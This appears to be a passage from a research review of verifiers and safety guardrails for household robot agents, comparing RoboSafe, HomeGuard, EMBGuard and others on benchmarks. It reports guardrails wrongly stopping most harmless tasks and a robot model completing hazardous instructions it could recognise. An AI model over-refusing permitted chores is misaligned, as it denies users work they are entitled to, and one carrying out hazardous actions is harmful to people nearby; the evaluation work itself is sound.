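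A broader study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), reports more favourable results for the same model. GPT-6 Astra reviewed the actions that π0.5 proposed and could revise them before the robot moved. This did substantially better than GPT-6 Astra alone, and better than the two models working together without the review. But GPT-6 Astra is itself a strong policy and could rewrite actions as well as check them, so the gain may come from combining two good policies.

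The same study found weaknesses that matter for a checker. GPT-6 Astra often struggled to tell whether an action had physically succeeded or which of the task's conditions was still unmet. It also lost track of side effects, such as a fridge it had left open.

A verifier may be able to learn a benchmark's conventions without training. When GPT-6 Astra studied demonstrations beforehand and wrote itself notes and helper programs, its success on four humanoid-robot tasks rose from 70.8% to 90.8% with no change to the model. A strong verifier could perhaps learn from similar notes that "lounging spot" means the sofa. No one has yet tried a late-2026 model as an untrained verifier on LangR or EB-ALFRED, with or without notes.

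### The self-critic in AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* provides another test of untrained checking, closer to household tasks. It builds agents from interchangeable parts and measures what each part adds. One part is Self-Refine, in which the model that proposed an action criticises it and can revise it before the agent acts. These are ALFRED success rates for an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting and remembers its recent steps:

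| Model | Without the critic | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3.5, 2B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Three of the four models did worse with the critic. This fits the VEGAS result for an untrained verifier, but seven ALFRED tasks are a very small sample, and in a separate task-by-task comparison GPT-5 mini completed the same single task with and without the critic. Rates of 0.2 and 0.5 can't come from one attempt at each of seven tasks, so the table must be based on a somewhat different set of attempts. The critic helped in other combinations. When several copies of the 9B model debated each action and used a long-term memory, adding the critic raised success from 0 to 0.4.

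Results were just as mixed on DeliveryBench, where the agent is a food courier in a simulated city and the score is its hourly profit. For the same kind of agent, the critic raised GPT-5's profit from $30.39 to $32.74 but cut Gemini 3 Flash's from $31.53 to $15.87. *AgentSpec* describes reflection as a general-purpose correction layer, but the results in its tables don't support that description.

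One DeliveryBench episode shows how a critic can help. The courier had collected two orders, but the simulator kept rejecting its command to put the food in the delivery bag. The critic first approved a rewritten command, which also failed. It then advised looking inside the bag and, after that, packing one order at a time, which worked. VEGAS could have done the same only if "look in the bag" had been among the policy's proposals.

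### The cost, and a verifier without a camera

With 16 candidates and five verdicts on each, VEGAS makes 16 × (5 + 1) = 96 model calls before every action. The calls for different candidates can run at the same time, so the delay grows much more slowly than the number of calls:

| Candidates | Verdicts per candidate | Model calls | Time per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 3 s |
| 4 | 5 | 24 | 5 s |
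| 8 | 5 | 48 | 6 s |
| 16 | 5 | 96 | 8 s |

The full version takes two minutes to make its decisions over a 15-step task, compared with 45 seconds for the policy alone. That may be acceptable for a robot that tidies up while its owner is out. But the full version also needs 1,440 model calls for the task. Singhi and colleagues ran them on data-centre graphics processors, and a robot relying on its own computer might have to make many of them one after another.

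They also trained a verifier using only the text, without the camera image. It did as well as the full version on LangR (71%) and almost as well on EB-ALFRED (47.5% against 49%). Their explanation is that the policy's reasoning already describes the scene in words, so the verifier still gets information about it. They also suspect that the benchmarks have few situations in which visual detail matters, such as objects that partly hide each other.

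The training data may be another reason. The invented episodes never ran, so they have no images, and the verifier was presumably trained on images from the successful episode paired with a description of the mistake. Training would then have done little to teach it to check the description against the images.

A verifier that relies on the policy's description can catch errors in reasoning but not in perception. If the policy mistakes a butter knife for a bread knife and writes that the bread knife is in reach, picking it up looks like the right next step. PRED might catch this error because it looks at an object again after picking it up.

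## RoboSafe, HomeGuard and EMBGuard: checks for physical hazards

An agent can't slice bread without a knife, but it can complete every step of heating a fork in the microwave, and the metal may spark and start a fire. JARVIS's affordance rules would allow every step, because forks are movable and microwaves can hold objects and be switched on. CAPE would have no error message to act on, because no step fails.

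In *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, Grover (2026) tested this difference on a real robot arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra. The instructions were household requests with an obvious hazard, such as putting a knife in a toy basket or chocolate on the cat's platter. The control program let the model give up if it couldn't achieve the goal. In 15 trials, the model never declined because of the hazard. It completed the instruction in four trials and gave up in the other 11, each time because of trouble moving the arm or the object.

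Grover then showed the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 hazardous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. It could recognise the hazards, but the control loop only requested the next movement and didn't prompt it to look for them. The sample is small, and Grover didn't test the question as a live check. Asking only at the start would also miss hazards that develop during the task.

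### How RoboSafe turns knowledge into conditions

*RoboSafe* (2025) introduces a guardrail that checks each skill, such as "turn on the microwave", just before the agent carries it out. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives the instruction, the camera image, the recent steps and the proposed action. It writes conditions as Python code, which a Python interpreter then runs.

The model uses a memory of past cases, which starts with eight simulated examples. Each case has a short explanation of why an action was risky or harmless in that situation, and conditions that a program can test, such as whether the agent is holding a knife, a fork or a hammer.

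Before each action, RoboSafe retrieves the three most relevant cases. The score for a stored case is

S = ω × [0.6 × cos(action) + 0.4 × cos(context)]

where the first cosine measures how similar the proposed action is to the stored one, and the second compares the scene, the instruction and the recent steps. The weight ω is larger for whichever label, risky or harmless, is rarer in memory, which keeps the many harmless cases from crowding out the risky ones. The model uses the retrieved cases as patterns and writes new conditions for the present scene. RoboSafe blocks the action if any condition detects a risk, so one badly written condition is enough to stop a harmless action.

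For the instruction "put fork into microwave and turn it on", the check would run roughly as follows:

1. The agent has put the fork inside and closed the door. It proposes switching the microwave on.
2. The model lists the visible objects with their states and materials. The door may hide the fork, but the record of recent steps shows where it went.
3. Using the retrieved cases, the model reasons that metal can spark in a microwave and writes a condition that tests for metal inside.
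4. The interpreter finds that the condition is met, and RoboSafe blocks the action.

If the microwave contained only food, the same condition would let the agent switch it on.

Running the condition as code makes step 4 exact, but steps 2 and 3 still depend on the model. If the model describes the fork as plastic, the code will correctly apply the condition to a false description.

RoboSafe also adds new cases to its memory, but only if their conditions run without an error, which doesn't test whether the judgement was right. If the model wrongly blocks a ceramic bowl, RoboSafe could store that case and retrieve it the next time somebody wants to heat soup.

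### Looking back for duties left undone

Some hazards arise because the agent skips a step. At the start of a task, RoboSafe's model reads the instruction and writes rules about the order of actions. A prerequisite rule requires one action before another, such as taking the fork out before switching the microwave on. An obligation rule requires a follow-up action within a set number of steps, and an adjacency rule requires one immediately afterward.

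One of the test tasks is to turn on a stove knob, then pick up a knife and slice an apple. Suppose the model writes the obligation "turn off the stove within two steps of turning it on":

| Agent's proposal | Steps since the stove came on | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Turn on the stove | 0 | Allow it and start counting |
| Find the knife | 1 | Allow it |
| Pick up the knife | 2 | Turn off the stove first, then pick up the knife |
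| Slice the apple | None, because the stove is off | Allow it |

RoboSafe thus repairs the plan instead of ending the task. A precondition test wouldn't add the missing step, just as it wouldn't in the beer task, where the fridge was left open.

The limit counts steps rather than minutes, which makes it a poor measure of overheating because steps vary in length. A pan may not be warm after two quick movements, but a single "wait" could be long enough to burn the food. The right limit also depends on the task. If the person wanted a boiled egg, switching the stove off after two steps would ruin it.

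### RoboSafe's results

RoboSafe was tested in AI2-THOR on SafeAgentBench, which has 750 tasks, 450 of them hazardous, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). The tests used three agents built on GPT-4o: ProgPrompt, which writes plans as code; ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting; and Reflexion, which reviews its failures in words.

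They compared RoboSafe with four other guardrails. ThinkSafe has a model judge each action, and Poex adds safety rules to the agent's prompt. AgentSpec is a language for hand-written safety rules, unrelated to the agent-building framework with the same name. GuardAgent was designed for software agents, and RoboSafe's designers gave it eight household examples. These are averages over the three agents, in percent:

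| Guardrail | Hazardous tasks refused for the right reason | Hazardous tasks carried out | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 84.1 | 96.2 |
| ThinkSafe | 86.7 | 7.6 | 24.1 |
| Poex | 11.1 | 74.9 | 39.1 |
| AgentSpec | 25.3 | 66.2 | 91.2 |
| GuardAgent | 33.0 | 54.2 | 53.9 |
| RoboSafe | 89.9 | 4.8 | 89.0 |

RoboSafe stopped hazards only slightly more often than ThinkSafe did. *RoboSafe* reports a 36.8% reduction in hazardous actions, which is the relative drop from ThinkSafe's rate of 7.56% to RoboSafe's 4.78%, or about eight tasks in 300. RoboSafe's main advantage is on harmless tasks, where ThinkSafe made the agents nearly useless.

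If a harmless task has ten steps and the errors are independent, RoboSafe's losses correspond to wrongly stopping about 0.8% of steps, and ThinkSafe's to about 13%.

The hazardous tasks in this test are easier to recognise than many accidents would be. For example, an instruction to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on describes the hazard, and RoboSafe's model receives that instruction as input. The instruction "heat the soup", given when somebody has left a spoon in the bowl, would better test whether the model uses the scene to detect hazards.

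A separate set of longer tasks tested whether agents observed safety requirements that involve several steps. Here a safe plan meets all the requirements on order and timing, and safe execution means that the agent also carried the plan out. These are averages over the same agents, in percent:

| Guardrail | Safe plan | Safe execution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| ThinkSafe | 6.0 | 4.0 |
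| Poex | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| AgentSpec | 9.3 | 6.0 |
| GuardAgent | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| RoboSafe | 36.7 | 32.0 |

The individual agents' scores are all multiples of two, which is consistent with a set of 50 tasks. If there were 50, the agents safely completed an average of 16 tasks, up from four. All three agents improved, and the improvement is too large to attribute easily to chance.

The other four guardrails all did slightly worse than using no guardrail. RoboSafe can add a missing step, such as switching the stove off, which refusing an action can't do. Its look-back rules therefore probably account for most of the gain, but the designers didn't test RoboSafe without them. Even with RoboSafe, the agents failed to complete 68% of the longer tasks safely.

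### HomeGuard: finding the objects that matter

RoboSafe's model turns the scene into a list of objects before it writes any conditions. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead marks the relevant parts of an image and then judges the instruction directly from it. It is designed for instructions that sound harmless but become dangerous in a particular room. For example, "Heat food in the microwave" is safe if the food is in a ceramic bowl but dangerous if the bowl is metal.

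HomeGuard first checks whether the instruction is openly destructive. It then draws a box around each target, an object the agent has to handle, and notes safety-related details such as its material or temperature. Next, it draws boxes around constraints, the nearby objects that could make the task dangerous. Finally, it assesses the risk and explains its decision.

In one example, the instruction is to pick up a sandwich, which is the target. HomeGuard marks two pieces of raw chicken on the same plate as the constraint and generates a warning that bacteria from the chicken could contaminate the sandwich. Before training, the same model focused on irrelevant photo frames and a television in the background.

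The training data contain 10,257 hazardous scenes and 5,710 safe ones, made by editing photographs of real rooms. Many scenes come in pairs that share an instruction, so the model has to use the image to tell them apart. In one pair, for example, one picture shows a metal bowl in the microwave and the other shows a ceramic bowl.

Lu and colleagues first trained the model on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

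r = F + S + 0.5E + 2P + 2(Bₜ + B꜀)

Here F rewards the correct format, S the correct verdict, E an explanation close to the reference, and P the correct choice from 33 safety principles. Bₜ and B꜀ measure how well the predicted target and constraint boxes match the true ones. Each is the area where the predicted and true boxes overlap, divided by the total area they cover, so a perfect match scores 1. A correct guess with badly placed boxes therefore earns much less than a correct verdict based on the right objects.

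The test set has 512 hazardous and 272 safe images. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Hazards flagged | Hazards flagged and correctly explained | Safe scenes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 8B, before training | 67.6 | 33.2 | 32.6 |
| HomeGuard, 8B | 91.0 | 74.9 | 13.1 |
| HomeGuard, 4B | 90.0 | 63.7 | 22.0 |
| HomeGuard, 4B, trained without the box rewards | 91.0 | 51.0 | 42.4 |
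| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.5 | 61.0 | 25.2 |

The box rewards hardly changed how many hazards the smaller HomeGuard flagged, but they roughly halved its false alarms. A model trained without them can still learn to treat kitchens in general as dangerous and object to too much. In another experiment, showing the model where to look also helped. When Lu and colleagues gave the untrained 4B model the true boxes, the share of hazards it flagged rose from 66.7% to 84.7%, and its false-alarm rate fell from 29.3% to 22.8%.

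HomeGuard's training and test images come from the same editing process, which probably raises its test scores. On SafeAgentBench images, which look quite different, the 8B version flagged 80.8% of hazards but also 30.7% of safe scenes.

### EMBGuard: one image and one action

EMBGuard judges a single proposed action rather than the whole instruction. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, define its task as

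(I, a) → (r, t, h)

where I is the camera image and a is the action. The output r states whether the action is risky, t gives one of seven types of risk, and h describes the hazard in words. The types are fire, electricity, slips and falls, cuts, crushing, contamination and toxic chemicals. Collisions aren't included because Choi and colleagues leave them to the agent's motion planner.

The 15,100 training pairs, each an image and an action, come from about 2,400 scenarios. Choi and colleagues varied the objects and actions independently, as in this example of a plant above a power strip:

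| Scene | Action | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Power strip below the plant | Water the plant | Electrical risk |
| Same power strip, with the plant on an unstable table | Water the plant | Electrical risk, not a falling object |
| Power strip below the plant | Move the power strip | Harmless |
| No power strip | Water the plant | Harmless |

A model that treats every power strip or every watering can as dangerous will get at least one of the four wrong. About 7,800 of the pairs are risky and 7,300 harmless. An image generator made the pictures, and GPT-5.1 checked that the important objects were in the right places.

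The 329 test items use real photographs from homes and laboratories, and 179 are risky and 150 harmless. The four-billion-parameter version of EMBGuard classified 54.3% of them correctly, and the two-billion-parameter version 51.6%. Always answering "risky" would score 54.4%. GPT-5.1 scored 55.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, so EMBGuard is close to the leading models of 2025 mainly because they also did badly. People scored 85.6% on a sample of the test.

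EMBGuard did better on 563 generated images that it hadn't seen in training. The larger version scored 71.2%, compared with 58.3% for the same model before training and 63.8% for always answering "risky". It seems to have learned something useful about generated scenes that carries over poorly to photographs.

EMBGuard often failed to identify the hazard in photographs it correctly flagged as risky. Its larger version described the right hazard in 14.6% of those cases. On HomeGuard's own test, the larger version of HomeGuard correctly explained 82% of the hazards it flagged. The tests differ too much to rank the two models, but HomeGuard's warnings look more useful to an agent that has to fix the problem.

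### From pictures to a running simulator

Both papers also use IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household scenarios with 388 safety risks. Lu and colleagues had HomeGuard give a planner safety tips before the planner acted. Choi and colleagues ran EMBGuard on the individual steps of prepared plans, so its verdicts didn't affect what happened next.

With HomeGuard's tips, the planner's task success rose from 61.4% to 73.9%, and the share of tasks completed safely rose from 29.5% to 45.7%. Unlike the picture scores, these results come from acting in the simulator. They suggest that advice can prevent some of the task failures that refusal would cause, because the planner can, for example, move a laptop out of the way before pouring a drink instead of refusing to pour it.

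The scores without HomeGuard are possible only if the number of tasks was a multiple of 44, and those with it only if the number was a multiple of 46, so the two runs apparently didn't cover quite the same tasks. If there were only 44 and 46 tasks, safe completions rose from 13 to 21, a gain of only about 1.6 standard errors. The planner was also the same 8B model from which Lu and colleagues trained HomeGuard. They didn't have the untrained model write the tips, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from training. Singhi and colleagues did make that comparison for VEGAS, their verifier of task success.

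EMBGuard's test covered 59 tasks, each with one risky step. The larger version raised false alarms on 38.5% of harmless steps, and the smaller version on 60%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both larger than EMBGuard, did so on 29% and 57% respectively.

Judging from the published figures, about one step in six was risky, the larger EMBGuard caught roughly 70% of the risky steps, and about three-quarters of its alarms were false. If the agent stopped at every alarm and errors were independent, it would get through five harmless steps in a row only about 9% of the time.

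Choi and colleagues also gave the guardrails' warnings to other models and compared each model's next action with a safe one chosen by people. The models chose the safe action 90.4% of the time when the warning had the right risk type and hazard, but only 28.4% of the time when both were wrong. Some of this difference may be because obvious hazards are easier both to identify and to fix. Still, the difference is a problem for EMBGuard, whose larger version identified the right hazard for only 23.4% of the risky steps it flagged.

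### The cost in harmless tasks

Wang, Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *MADRA*, found that prompting a single model to reason about safety made it refuse up to 40% of harmless household instructions. Their test includes harmless instructions that resemble dangerous ones, such as putting a ceramic bowl in the microwave rather than a metal one. When several models debated and another model judged their arguments, the system refused fewer harmless tasks and still rejected about 92% of the unsafe ones.

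An independent test poses the most serious challenge to RoboSafe's results. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran RoboSafe with a different GPT-4o agent on SafeAgentBench's 300 harmless tasks, and it wrongly stopped 91% of them. The agent completed 65% of the tasks without RoboSafe and 11% with it. RoboSafe's designers had measured a smaller drop, from 96% to 89%.

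The weaker agent can't explain this by itself, because the 91% measures interventions by the guardrail, not the agent's own failures. Differences in setup could matter, since RoboSafe's conditions depend on how the program describes the scene and which cases are in memory. Wang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to overly sensitive conditions. They found the same problem with an agent built on DeepSeek-V3.2, where RoboSafe stopped 75% of harmless tasks. It would be unwise to rely on the 89% figure until someone explains the discrepancy.

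When EMBGuard checked the GPT-4o agent's plan together with a camera image, it stopped 19% of the harmless tasks, and completion fell to 50%. When it had only the text, it stopped 31%, and completion fell to 46%. AgentSpec's hand-written rules stopped only 3%, but they had missed most of the hazards in the test by RoboSafe's designers.

For ordinary mistakes, a missed error and a false alarm can both lose one task. A missed hazard can do much more damage, so the break-even point is different. Let h be the share of cases that are hazardous, c the share of hazards that the guardrail catches, and f the share of harmless cases it wrongly stops. Let K be the harm from one hazard, measured in lost harmless tasks. If every false alarm loses a task, the guardrail is worth having when

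hcK > (1 − h)f

If one case in a hundred is hazardous, HomeGuard's larger version, judged by its results on its own image test, would be worth using when a hazard is at least 14 times as bad as a lost task. For EMBGuard's larger version, the threshold based on its IS-Bench results is about 54 times. For RoboSafe, with the 91% false-alarm rate, it would be about 90 times even if RoboSafe caught every hazard.

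These numbers are only illustrative, partly because the tests count different things (tasks, scenes and single steps), but they show why one threshold doesn't suit every hazard. Preventing a kitchen fire is worth far more than 90 lost chores, but preventing a small cut may not be worth that many. All three systems still only decide whether something is risky or not. EMBGuard's risk types could support different thresholds if it identified them more reliably. An agent could also ask the person before stopping, which would make a false alarm much less disruptive.

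### The delay

*RoboSafe* reports that checking and carrying out an action took 0.15 seconds, compared with 0.13 for the agent alone. The extra 0.02 seconds presumably covers running the conditions but not the model call that writes them. Wang and colleagues measured about 23 seconds of checking per harmless task with the GPT-4o agent. Tasks took 4.45 times as long overall, even though RoboSafe stopped most of them.

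HomeGuard takes roughly ten seconds per judgement, which is tolerable once per instruction, but checking before each of 15 steps would add about two and a half minutes. The larger EMBGuard takes 0.72 seconds, or about 11 seconds over the same 15 steps, which makes checking every step much more practical.

Most household simulators pause while the agent and its guardrail decide, so a slow check delays the agent but can't make it act on outdated information. *RT-Safe* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which the world keeps changing during these decisions. Models ranked differently under this condition, so safety in a paused simulator doesn't reliably predict safety in real time. In a home, a guardrail could approve pouring water because the counter is clear, and somebody could put a phone there before the approval arrives.
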